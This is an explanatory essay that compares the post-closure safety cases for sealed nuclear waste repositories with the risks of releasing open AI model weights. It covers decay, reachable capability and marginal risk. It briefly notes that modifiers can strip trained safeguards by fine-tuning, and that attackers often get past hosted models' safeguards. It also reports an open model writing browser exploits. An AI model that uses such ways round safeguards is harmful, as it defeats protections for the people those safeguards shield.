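# How sealed radioactive waste repositories differ from released AI model weights, and which safety-case methods carry over

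## What is being compared: safety after the maker has lost control

A deep geological repository is an engineered facility, hundreds of metres underground, where a country permanently disposes of its most dangerous radioactive waste. Model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how an AI model responds to an input. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and change the model. Repositories and weights have almost nothing in common as objects, but in both cases people still need protection after the maker has given up control. A repository's operator will eventually seal the last tunnel and leave, while a developer gives up control of the weights on the day they are uploaded.

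### A repository, from the inside outwards

Finland has got furthest with building a repository for spent nuclear fuel. In October 2026 its government licensed the waste company Posiva to operate the Onkalo repository on the island of Olkiluoto. This is the first operating licence anywhere for a spent-fuel repository, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva must still finish tests and inspections before it can start, and it gave no opening date, according to ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026).

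The waste form is the solid material that holds the radioactive atoms. At Onkalo, it is the spent fuel itself. A plant on the surface will seal the fuel into iron-and-copper canisters, which will go into tunnels 400 to 450 metres down, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). Each canister will have its own hole in a tunnel floor. Posiva drilled the first of these holes in August 2026, 8.4 metres deep and 1.75 metres across, in 1.9-billion-year-old bedrock, according to Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository* (2026).

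A buffer of bentonite, a clay that swells when it takes up water, surrounds the canister, and more swelling clay backfills the tunnel above, according to World Nuclear News' *Work starts on first disposal tunnel at Finnish repository*. A concrete plug then closes the tunnel. American Nuclear Society's *Finland begins trial run of Onkalo repository* describes Posiva's plan to rehearse these steps with four canisters in a 70-metre tunnel. The host rock surrounds all of this. Posiva chose the site because its rock lets very little water through and earthquakes rarely disturb it.

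These layers are meant to provide containment, which keeps the radioactive atoms inside the waste, its packaging and the facility, and isolation, which keeps the waste away from the places where people live and the water they use. Posiva claims that the sealed canisters and a few metres of rock will contain everything for at least 100,000 years. *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2013) makes a more cautious claim about repositories in general, that nobody can guarantee complete containment for as long as the waste stays dangerous, and that a repository must therefore also ensure that whatever escapes poses no unacceptable risk.

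### The safety case

A regulator cannot wait 100,000 years to see whether a repository design worked, so it has to decide on the basis of an argument, which the field calls a safety case. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency defines a safety case as a "formal compilation of evidence, analyses and arguments" that quantify and substantiate the claim that the repository will be safe. An earlier version of the same guidance, *Post-closure Safety Case for Geological Repositories* (2004), states the condition that matters most here, which is that the repository must stay safe after its operator has closed it and nobody can count on active control.

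A safety assessment analyzes how radioactive atoms might get out, how likely that is, and what it would do to people. A safety case includes those results and supports them with evidence that does not come from computer models, an account of the open questions, and a statement of how confident its writers are. In 2004 the agency compared a safety case to a legal case, in which a court weighs several lines of evidence and judges the quality of each. If one line is weak, others may make up for it.

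The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes the international safety standards in this area, adds two demands in passages that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reprints. At every step, the safety case must set out the remaining uncertainties, their significance for safety and a plan for dealing with them. The assessment must also be specific to the site, because engineers cannot standardise a host rock as they can a machine.

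Operators write the safety case more than once. An early version can rest on generic assumptions about the rock, but the version that supports a construction licence needs facts about the actual site, and later versions include what operators learn during excavation. In Finland, Xinhua reports, the regulator STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years supervising and assessing Posiva's repository project since 2000. STUK still proposed that Posiva update its long-term safety case once the disposal system is running.

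### Why the safety has to be passive

The safety case must rely on passive safety, which needs no continuing human action, money or knowledge. Copper, clay and rock can provide it because they keep containing the waste even if no one remembers it is there.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency gives a practical reason and an ethical reason for the rule. The practical reason is that later societies may lack the interest or the ability to keep up monitoring and controls. The ethical reason is that later generations should carry as little of the burden of care as possible, so closing a repository is meant to end the need for active control. The ethical reason would hold even if the practical one did not. A stable and competent state in the year 2500 could perhaps guard the waste, but it would be paying to look after waste from electricity it never used. The IAEA's *Leadership, Management and Culture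 for Safety in Radioactive Waste Management* traces the same idea to the agency's fundamental principles, which require the generations that produce the waste to find and apply the solution.

A closed site may still be watched. Most nations are considering archives, land-registry restrictions or warning markers, and the OECD agency does not want to discourage them. But the safety case may not rely on records and markers to keep people out for more than a few centuries.

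### Three periods of oversight

Control over a repository fades in stages. Weiss, Larsson and colleagues (2013), in *Radiological Protection in Geological Disposal of Long-lived Solid Radioactive Waste*, set out those stages for the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations many national regulators draw on. The document is usually known as Publication 122. It divides the life of a facility by the amount of oversight, or "watchful care", that people still give it:

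- Direct oversight lasts while the operator is running the facility under active supervision.
- Indirect oversight begins when the operator has sealed the facility partly or fully. Regulators, other public bodies or society at large may go on monitoring for leaks, checking that people respect restrictions on the land, and keeping records.
- No oversight is the period after people have lost the memory of the repository.

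Once the operator has sealed the facility, protection relies on the controls that the designers built in, even while somebody is still watching. Oversight allows the authorities to take protective measures if a severe event that the designers did not plan for damages the repository during the first two periods. Weiss and colleagues warn that once the repository has been forgotten, an authority might not even understand where the radiation was coming from.

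Designers are still responsible, at the design stage, for safety after the repository has been forgotten. Weiss and colleagues treat exposures from the evolution that the designers planned for as planned exposures in all three periods, including the one when nobody is in charge. The recommended design criterion is 0.3 millisieverts a year for the population (a millisievert is a unit of radiation dose; the limit for workers is 20 a year), and it covers people who don't know the repository exists.

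### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights using examples until the model produces useful output. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let users reach the model through a chatbot or a programming interface. It can also release the weights for download, which lets anyone run the model on their own or rented computers. People often call such models open source, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-weight" instead, because most of these releases leave out the training data and code.

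There are good reasons to publish model weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and released weights let people without that much money study one or adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking. Users can also keep sensitive data on their own devices. People download weights to use them, whereas the IAEA defines radioactive waste as material for which nobody foresees a further use.

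A developer that hosts its own model has a set of controls which it loses at the moment of publication:

- It can no longer monitor use. A host can log requests and screen them for signs of harm, but a downloaded copy runs on a machine that the developer cannot see.
- It can no longer revoke access. A host can shut out an abusive customer, whereas someone with a copy of the weights needs nobody's permission to go on using them.
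- It cannot withdraw the model. Platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where people find and share models and code, can take down their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual malicious users. A motivated one can still find a copy that someone has rehosted or stored.
- It cannot be sure of repairing the model. A host can give every user a fix at once. After a release the developer can only offer a new version and hope, and companies that have built the old one into their products inherit its flaws.

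The safeguards that the developer trained into the weights are released with them. Repository engineers call safety passive when it doesn't require anyone to act. By that definition, a release's only passive safety comes from these safeguards and from the developer having kept dangerous knowledge out of the model. But modifiers, the people who change released weights for good or ill, can often remove the safeguards with some further training.

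Judging from the two sets of definitions, the three periods in Publication 122 apply loosely to a release. Direct oversight of Onkalo should last for decades, since Posiva applied for a licence running to the end of 2070, but direct oversight of weights ends when they are uploaded. Platforms, researchers and governments may then monitor how people use the model. This resembles indirect oversight, except that the people monitoring a repository know where the waste is. The last period, when the repository has been forgotten, hardly applies, because people seldom worry that a released model will be forgotten.

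### Why try the comparison at all

For both repositories and released weights, the maker has to finish the safety argument before giving up control, because afterwards it may be unable to act on anything it learns. AI governance already uses the term "safety case", which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given operational context". A hosted model has such a context, but released weights run in whatever context the person who downloaded them has built, so a safety argument for a release must hold in the developer's absence. Repository engineers have worked on such arguments for decades, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency hoped that its guidance would interest safety experts in other fields.

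Post-closure safety cases for spent fuel have no track record, though. Finland's licence is the first of its kind, so no spent-fuel repository has yet been through the period these cases cover, although regulators and reviewers have tested the arguments hard. AI developers could borrow this way of arguing, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a proven success.

AI researchers have often drawn on nuclear history, but mostly on parts other than waste disposal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Some discuss the years between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, or the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal to put atomic technology under international control. Others adapt strategic ideas, such as turning mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction",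 where rival powers threaten each other's AI infrastructure. Many discuss arms control treaties, or the IAEA as a model for an international AI agency. A newer group draws on the regulation of nuclear power, such as liability law, incident reporting, and the duty to show that risks stay below a set threshold.

She does not discuss waste disposal. That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried the comparison, since the search terms she gives as examples, such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", would probably have missed a paper on repositories. She also reports a point from Sastry and colleagues that the proliferation risk from releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. Repositories are no exception, because nobody can copy a canister of spent fuel for free. They resemble released weights only in the maker's position after giving up control.

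Critics of nuclear analogies object that AI differs too much from nuclear technology because it is software with uses across the whole economy, is built mostly by private companies, and changes fast. Hatz replies that an analogy can be good without providing an institution to copy. Researchers also use the nuclear precedent to borrow concepts, to learn what will not work, and to make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. Cautionary lessons depend on the differences, which can explain why a policy that succeeded for nuclear technology would fail for AI.

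This seems right, but it makes things a little too easy. If a method that carries over teaches something and a method that fails teaches something too, no comparison could ever turn out to be useless. A stricter test is to ask which property of the waste or the rock makes a given repository method work, and then whether released weights have that property. These are the differences most likely to cause trouble:

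- Radioactive waste decays, and a file of weights does not.
- Regulators hold a repository to a fixed dose criterion, while much of the debate about a release concerns marginal risk, the risk it adds to a world that already contains other models.
- Deep rock changes over geological time, but the tools that people attach to a model can change within months.
- The intruder in most repository planning is someone who drills in by accident, whereas modifiers change weights on purpose.
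- Canister, clay and rock are physically separate barriers, but the safeguards inside a model sit in the same numbers that a modifier can edit.
- The waste stays in one known place, where a later generation could in principle dig it up, and nobody can say how many copies of a released model exist.

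## Intrinsic hazard over time: waste decays, weights do not

Intrinsic hazard is the harm a thing could do if nothing stood between it and people. In most radioactive waste, it falls over time without intervention, at a rate physicists can calculate, and repository designers rely heavily on this decline. The developer of a released model has no comparable decline to rely on, and what people can get out of a fixed set of weights tends to increase.

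### The decay law

A radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in any given year, however old it is. A large collection of identical atoms therefore shrinks by the same fraction in equal stretches of time. If N0 is the number of atoms at the start and T is the half-life, the time in which half of them decay, then the number left after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(−t/T)

Caesium-137, which forms when uranium atoms split in a reactor, has a half-life of about 30 years. After 300 years, or ten half-lives, only about a thousandth of it remains. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so about 99% of it remains after 300 years, and it takes about 240,000 years to fall to a thousandth.

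Atoms with short half-lives are a more intense source of radiation while they last. The activity of N atoms with half-life T, meaning the number of decays per second, is N × (ln 2)/T, so a given number of caesium-137 atoms is about 800 times as active as the same number of plutonium-239 atoms. Different substances therefore dominate the hazard at different times. Hedin (1997), in *Spent nuclear fuel*, a report for the Swedish waste company SKB, calculates that after 10,000 years plutonium-239 accounts for half of the harm that spent fuel would do if someone swallowed it. The amount of plutonium has hardly changed by then, but most of the other radioactive substances have disappeared.

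Spent fuel contains hundreds of kinds of radioactive atom, so it has no single half-life. Its activity falls steeply at first, then more and more slowly. *Nature of the Hazard* (2005), a briefing by Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), gives the activity of Canadian fuel as about 1% of its initial value after one year, 0.1% after ten years and 0.01% after a hundred. Over a million years, the activity drops roughly a millionfold, to about the level of natural uranium.

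The harm the fuel could do to someone standing next to it depends on more than its activity. As a measure of that harm, NWMO lists the radiation at 30 centimetres from one unshielded fuel bundle, which holds about 19 kilograms of uranium, and how long a person could stay there before reaching the yearly limit of 1 millisievert for the Canadian public.

| Age of the fuel | Dose rate (millisieverts per hour) | Time to reach the yearly limit |
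|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1,150 | 3 seconds |
| 100 years | 360 | 10 seconds |
| 200 years | 37 | 97 seconds |
| 500 years | 0.82 | 1.2 hours |
| 1,000,000 years | 0.009 | 110 hours |

At 50 years, spending about four hours beside the bundle could be fatal. The dose rate then falls about 1,400-fold by year 500, but only about another 90-fold over the rest of the million years.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Considering Timescales in the Post-closure Safety of Geological Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2009) makes the same point with a French calculation of the dose to workers who drill through a waste package and bring up a core. The agency uses the result to illustrate intrinsic hazard, because the dose from any other unshielded contact would follow a similar trend. The dose falls over time, but some remains after a million years, mostly from the decay products of neptunium-237. The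 agency concludes that spent fuel and some other long-lived wastes "can never be said to be intrinsically harmless".

### Waste that grows more hazardous

An atom that decays often turns into another radioactive atom, which physicists call its daughter. If A is the parent and B the daughter, the amount of B changes at the rate

dN_B/dt = λ_A N_A − λ_B N_B, where λ = (ln 2)/T

The first term is the supply of new B atoms and the second is the loss of existing ones. B accumulates while supply exceeds loss, a process called ingrowth. Hedin's main example in spent fuel is americium-241, which forms when plutonium-241 decays. This isotope dominates the toxicity of swallowed fuel from about 40 years after the fuel leaves the reactor until more than 1,000 years later.

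Ingrowth only slows the overall decline in spent fuel, but it causes a rise in depleted uranium, the material left over when a plant has made enriched fuel. Most of the radioactivity in uranium ore comes from decay products that have built up in it. The mill separates these from the uranium, which then slowly produces new ones. According to *Background Information on Depleted Uranium*, a page by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the radiological hazard of depleted uranium keeps increasing and peaks only after a million years. Typical low-level waste loses much of its hazard within a few hundred years. The NRC originally wrote its disposal rules without explicitly considering large quantities of depleted uranium, and in 2009 the Commission told its staff to start work on a possible revision. The US Department of Energy stores about 750,000 tonnes of depleted uranium.

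Of all these wastes, depleted uranium is the most like released weights. Its hazard is near its lowest in the first century after disposal and grows as its decay products build up. Engineers can calculate this growth, though, and they know it has a limit because the decay products can come only from the uranium already there.

### What decay does for a safety case

Hedin describes risk as the product of the waste's toxicity and its accessibility, meaning how much people can be exposed to it. Engineers can do little about the toxicity, so they work on accessibility. Because toxicity falls by itself, the barriers can become less effective over time without increasing the risk. If toxicity has fallen to a hundredth of its original level and a barrier lets through a hundred times as much waste, the risk is unchanged.

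Because radioactive waste decays, designers can concentrate the strongest protection in the early period. The Nuclear Energy Agency notes that the waste makes its greatest demands on a repository early on, which is a reason to seal spent fuel in containers that should hold practically everything for at least several hundred years. The containers have to last until most of the caesium has decayed. After that, the rock and clay mainly have to slow the movement of whatever escapes. Weiss and colleagues point out that containment gives the waste time to decay and also delays and reduces any eventual release.

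In a Swiss calculation that the Nuclear Energy Agency reproduces, waste is set in glass and buried in clay rock. Nearly all of the toxicity stays inside the glass for about 100,000 years. After about ten million years, decay has cut the total toxicity about 100,000-fold, and a tenth of what remains has moved into the surrounding clay. The clay then holds around a millionth of the original toxicity.

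Decay also helps with uncertainty. The further into the future a safety case extends, the less sure its writers can be about the state of the canisters, the groundwater or the people above. If the waste stayed as dangerous as on the first day, they would have to add more and more protection to cover what they don't know. The agency says that the falling hazard "partly" offsets the growing uncertainty.

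Decay only partly compensates for uncertainty about the future, because the hazard never reaches zero and the uncertainty keeps growing. A repository that contains its waste well delays any release until the distant future. The waste is much less hazardous by then, but the designers have to make claims about the period they know least about.

The trade is worthwhile because decay is the best-understood part of the argument. The Nuclear Energy Agency says precise predictions are impossible over long timescales, though the total radioactive inventory may be an exception. Even the inventory is slightly uncertain, since physicists had revised the half-lives of selenium-79 and tin-126 within the previous decade. Still, analysts preparing a safety case can predict the hazard in year 50,000 with far more confidence than they can predict who will be living on the surface.

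### Why weights have no half-life

Disks fail, but copies of model weights are exact, so the numbers in a file that someone keeps copying will be the same in 300 years as they are today.

If weights differed from radioactive waste only in not decaying, they would resemble stable toxic chemicals. The Nuclear Energy Agency observes that these chemicals stay equally toxic forever. Society already lives with them, but the way regulators handle them is a poor model for long-term planning. Safety assessments for shallow chemical landfills typically look ahead only tens of years, or occasionally hundreds.

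But a drum of arsenic does not become more poisonous when somebody invents a better drum. With weights, the result depends on what people build around them and on how they train them further. Reachable capability is what a fixed set of weights can be made to do in this way. Write w for the released weights, M(t) for all the methods of training and using models that people know at time t, and P(w, m) for how well the weights perform a task with method m. Then

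C(w, t) = the highest value of P(w, m) for any m in M(t)

As long as people do not forget old methods, M(t) cannot shrink, so C cannot fall. This is an inference from the definition, and measurements are needed to find out whether C rises and how fast.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues published an early review of methods for improving trained models, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, in 2023. They sorted the methods into tool use, prompting, scaffolding (software that directs a model through a task in steps), solution selection and data generation. They compared the methods by estimating how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. For most methods the answer was more than five times as much, and for some it was more than twenty times. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, typically took less than 1% of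 the computation used in the original training. They ran no experiments of their own, and the models of 2023 are now old, but their warning that many different people could make such improvements applies directly to released weights.

Solution selection shows how extra computation can help without any new invention. The model produces many answers and some procedure picks the best one. Suppose that a single attempt succeeds with probability p, that attempts are independent, and that the procedure always recognises a success. Then k attempts succeed with probability

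1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 5%, at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeds 92% of the time. If the price of computation halves every h years, a fixed budget that buys k0 attempts today will buy k0 × 2^(t/h) attempts after t years, which is the decay law with the sign of the exponent reversed. Real attempts are not independent, many tasks have no reliable checker, and falling prices are an economic trend that could stop. But anyone who has the file and can afford more computing time can get higher capability this way.

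### What later software has done for fixed weights

Much of the recent work concerns the harness, the software around a model that controls what information it receives, which tools it can use and how its output is checked. *Self-Harness* (2026) changed only this software, keeping each model, its tools and its computing budget fixed. Scores rose in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The largest increase was on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that involve using apps, where the open-weight model GLM-5 rose from 44.4% to 85.0%.

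The absence of declines is partly a result of the method, which rejects any change to the harness that helps on one set of tasks and hurts on another. A large gain can also mean that the first harness was poor. But a developer who had tested GLM-5 with that first harness and published the weights because of its 44% score would still have underestimated what the model could do.

Other results show smaller effects in the same direction. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) applied a harness developed on one set of training runs, unchanged, to PostTrainBench, which scores how well an AI agent can improve other models by further training. The average score rose from 30.3 to 37.2 with GLM-5.2 and from 35.7 to 42.3 with Claude Opus 4.8. *Mingbird* (2026), which tests small open models on local machines, cites a preregistered comparison by Starace in which changing the scaffold shifted a single model's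 score by up to 28 points.

People with the weights can do more than people with only hosted access, because they can train the model to use its new harness. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) compared this with adding the same harness after training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in 2024, training with the harness did better by 20.7 percentage points with one harness and by 22.5 with a more elaborate one.

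There is also evidence against a general rule. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 12B seemed to improve from 0.330 to 0.386 over ten rounds of harness changes, but those scores came from different machines on different days. When the researchers tested the first and last harnesses on the same machine on the same night, the gain shrank to 0.019 on the development tasks and 0.012 on the held-back tasks, both within the noise. The largest class of failures came from the model's limited ability to plan, which a better harness does little to fix. Further training did not clearly help on the held-back tasks either.

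So reachable capability often rises, sometimes by a lot, but it can also stop rising for a particular model and method. None of these studies tracks one set of weights over several years, and they measure ordinary tasks such as coding and using apps, so their scores are only indirect evidence that the hazard grows.

That inference is more plausible because AI models have started to improve other models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers instruct a stronger model to build a harness for a weaker one, study its failures and keep refining the harness until progress stops. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes an earlier system, Meta-Harness, in which a leading model searches for a harness for another model, and reports that this improved accuracy in sorting text into categories. If such methods keep working, every advance in frontier models could also increase what people can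 do with weights released years before, whereas building a better reactor does not make existing spent fuel more hazardous.

### Do old weights become harmless?

One could object that this is rather theoretical, because most users lose interest in old models as better and often cheaper ones appear, and the software needed to run an old model may stop working on current machines. On this view, weights do have something like a half-life, set by fashion and obsolescence.

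Hedin illustrates the distinction between hazard and exposure with a driver tempted to park illegally while most of the town's parking wardens are on strike. The driver is unlikely to get a fine, but the fine is as large as ever. Disuse lowers exposure in the same way. Fewer people run the old model, so fewer are likely to misuse it, but the weights can still do everything they could before.

Disuse is also a weak way to keep exposure low. Unlike the rock above a repository, which obstructs everyone, it doesn't stop a person who has a stored copy and a reason to use it. Outdated software would add some work, but a programmer who knows the model's design can write new code to run the weights. Old models also fall out of use more slowly than the objection assumes, since researchers were still training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in 2026.

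Some of what a model contains does lose its hazard. Knowledge of a security flaw in a particular program, for example, is of little use once nobody runs the program. But that loss depends on a change in the world whose timing nobody could predict from the weights, and the model would keep any general skill at finding flaws. The stronger argument for obsolescence, that a malicious user would choose a newer model, may be right, but it concerns the marginal risk of the old weights rather than their intrinsic hazard.

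### Waiting for the hazard to fade

A repository engineer can argue that a container only needs to hold until the caesium has decayed, because the hazard falls at a known rate and the container can plausibly outlast the dangerous period. Even for spent fuel this argument is incomplete, since the plutonium outlasts the caesium and the rock has to contain what remains.

The argument's first step fails for released weights because they contain nothing that fades on a schedule, so there is no date after which a safeguard can safely fail. In Hedin's product of hazard and accessibility, if reachable capability rises, accessibility has to fall just to keep the risk constant, so safeguards that the developer can no longer repair would have to get stronger with age. A rising hazard also adds to the growth of uncertainty, which decay partly offsets in a repository.

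A developer could still make a time-limited argument on other grounds, for instance that a safeguard need only delay misuse until software companies have repaired a known set of flaws. That could be a good argument if the repairs are under way, but it depends on other people finishing them in time, whereas caesium decays without human action.

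## Marginal risk: a hazard judged against a moving baseline

If people can do more with a released model every year, the only reassuring argument left to its developer is that they can do even more with other developers' models. This argument is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds compared with not releasing the model. A release that duplicates a model anyone can already download may have a high intrinsic hazard but almost no marginal risk. Repository regulators instead judge waste against a limit that does not depend on what others have buried.

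### The difference between two worlds

Let H1(t) be the expected harm per year at time t if the developer publishes the weights, and H0(t) the expected harm per year if it does not. The marginal risk of the release is the difference, added up over time:

marginal risk = ∫ [H1(t) − H0(t)] dt

H0 includes the state of the world on the day before the release and whatever other developers would have published later. Only one of the two worlds, with or without the release, ever happens, so someone always has to estimate the other.

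Suppose a release gives malicious users a capability that causes 3 expected harms a year, and another developer would have published an equivalent model 4 months later. The release adds 3 × 4/12 = 1 expected harm. The 3 expected harms a year after that would have happened anyway, so they are not attributed to the release.

People were already using the concept in debates about the open models of 2023. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a convening at Columbia University, summarises a policy brief that asked practitioners to judge open models "relative to (a) closed models or (b) pre-existing technologies". In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this into a six-step procedure. The assessor specifies the threat, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, presents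 evidence of the added risk, judges how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete study may still be right. They then worked through two cases themselves, which show that the method does not always favour release. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because attackers and defenders had used such tools for years. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and run it on a laptop.

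Interest has grown since then. Bengio and colleagues present marginal risk as one approach to open-weight policy, though a complex one in practice. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that frontier companies increasingly focus on it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses it to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. A release that exceeds the frontier of closed models gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, one at the same level gets standardised tests, and one well below gets lighter treatment. A model with fixed capabilities could therefore qualify for less scrutiny just because its developer waited to release it.

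The method is popular partly for a practical reason. GovAI considers marginal risk generally easier to measure than total, or absolute, risk. In an uplift study, for example, researchers compare how well one group does with the internet and another does with the internet plus a model. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI. Even when the true outcomes are delayed, expensive to find out or unknowable, comparing the two processes can show whether the new one is worse.

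### Why marginal risk might fall as others catch up

The case for releasing a model that others will soon match has three premises:

- Equal capability soon becomes available elsewhere.
- The alternative is as usable for harm as the released model.
- The release did not itself speed up the alternative's arrival.

If all three premises are true, the marginal risk is the yearly harm multiplied by a short lead time, and it approaches zero when an equivalent is already available. The logic is sound, so any disagreement has to be about the premises.

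### How soon equal capability arrives

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate was three months, so the gap has widened slightly (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

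Other measures differ, according to results collected on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis.

| Measure | How far open models trail | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, average | about 3 months | October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
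| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months | June 2026 | yaroslavvb |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| ECI for cyber tasks | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |

The cyber figure is the closest to a real misuse, and it is longer than the general figures, which may themselves be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The paper also notes that private tests could overstate the gap if testers reach open models through outside providers that degrade their performance. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, adds that both Epoch and CAISI, a US government testing centre, run models in simple standard set-ups instead of the harnesses developers train them for.

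A lag of only a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, but yaroslavvb notes that the best closed model had already reached 60.

All these numbers measure how long open models take to match closed ones. If closed models count as alternatives, equal capability was already available months before a typical open release. If only other open models count, the relevant number is how long one open model takes to overtake another, and Epoch AI's data give some idea of it. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out with open weights on 1 December 2025 and scored 146.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, also open, came out eight weeks later and scored 148.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 had overtaken an open Qwen model released about four months earlier, in July. The uncertainty ranges of these scores overlap widely, so the exact order is doubtful, but open developers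 seem to catch up with each other within months.

That makes the premise plausible for general ability today. It is weaker for a release that leads in a specific dangerous skill, because a general index could miss that lead. The premise also depends on rivals continuing to publish their models. If open developers started holding back their strongest models, the next open release would stay ahead for longer, and its marginal risk would be higher.

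### When the alternative has working safeguards

Many people who say "equal capability already exists" are thinking of closed models. Anyone who wants to cause harm with a closed model has to get past its host's controls. Developers can publish filters with open weights, but anyone running the model can switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

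Suppose a released model would cause h harms a year if there were no alternatives, and the host of an equally capable closed model prevents a share s of those harms. Without the release, (1 − s) × h harms would still occur each year, so the release adds s × h a year until an equally capable model without safeguards appears. In an invented example where h = 3, s = 90% and the next comparable open release would have come a year later, the marginal risk is 2.7 harms, even though equal capability was available from the first day. If the host prevents only 20% of the harms, the marginal risk is 0.6.

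Better safeguards on closed models therefore increase the marginal risk of open releases. An open developer can truthfully report that its model is no more capable than a closed one, yet releasing it can still add most of the harm that the closed developer worked to prevent.

How large s is depends on the misuse. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a release is safe because it is closed, since users can get around its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still succeed at a high rate, although developers have made progress. A host also has trouble recognising some misuse. Defenders routinely look for vulnerabilities in their own programs, so an attacker's request for help finding them can look just like a defender's.

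For sexual images of real people, s seems to be much higher, because a host can refuse to make them, while users of an open model can easily remove the restriction. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025, first edition) cites several studies which found that open image models such as Stable Diffusion had significantly increased the number of such images and the amount of child sexual abuse material. It also cites early studies in which chatbots from 2023 did not help people find information about biological weapons significantly better than the internet did, though those chatbots were far weaker than today's models.

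The 2024 judgement on cyber risk is also dated. Kapoor and colleagues then knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with open models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The work was done by researchers rather than criminals, and closed models had reached GLM-5.3's general cyber level 6 to 7 months earlier. How much risk the release added therefore depends on how often a company hosting a closed model would have stopped someone from doing the same thing, which Epoch's lag figures do not measure.

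Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open models need so much computing power and skill that the danger is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But they also describe how a professional team could strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less.

So the premise is strong when the alternative is another open model that people can run just as cheaply, and much weaker when it is a closed model whose safeguards usually work.

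### When a release speeds up its own alternatives

In the example with one added harm, the other developer would have published after 4 months with or without the release. Suppose instead that it would have needed 12 months on its own, but took only 4 because it could study and build on the released weights. The release then added 3 × 12/12 = 3 harms, because without it malicious users would have waited 12 months for the capability. Someone looking back might still calculate one added harm, because they would see that an equivalent was published after 4 months.

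Supporters of openness describe the same mechanism as a benefit. Tse and colleagues say that open weights reduce the computing power, money and time that developers need to build on frontier capabilities. This would probably speed up harmful models as well as useful ones. Nobody knows the size of the effect, though, and it may be tiny for a release that follows several similar open models.

A release can also change how cautious other developers are. GovAI reports that some companies' safety frameworks allow them to lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. GovAI calls the general focus on marginal risk sensible, but this provision makes the baseline partly circular. If one company weakens its safeguards in response to a second, a third can cite both. Two developers can even each justify a release by saying that the other would soon have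 released a model, although neither would have gone first.

### Small additions that compound

Risk can build up across releases even if every developer estimates its own marginal risk correctly. Each release may add only a little to the existing risk, but the next developer takes the higher level as its baseline. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water.

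Again with invented numbers, let twenty releases each add 5% to the risk current at the time, and let none of the additions fade. The total risk is then multiplied by

1.05^20 ≈ 2.65

If each of 20 successive model releases raises risk by 5% over the level just before it, risk ends up 165% higher than it was before the first release. Bengio and colleagues repeat the warning about compounding in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

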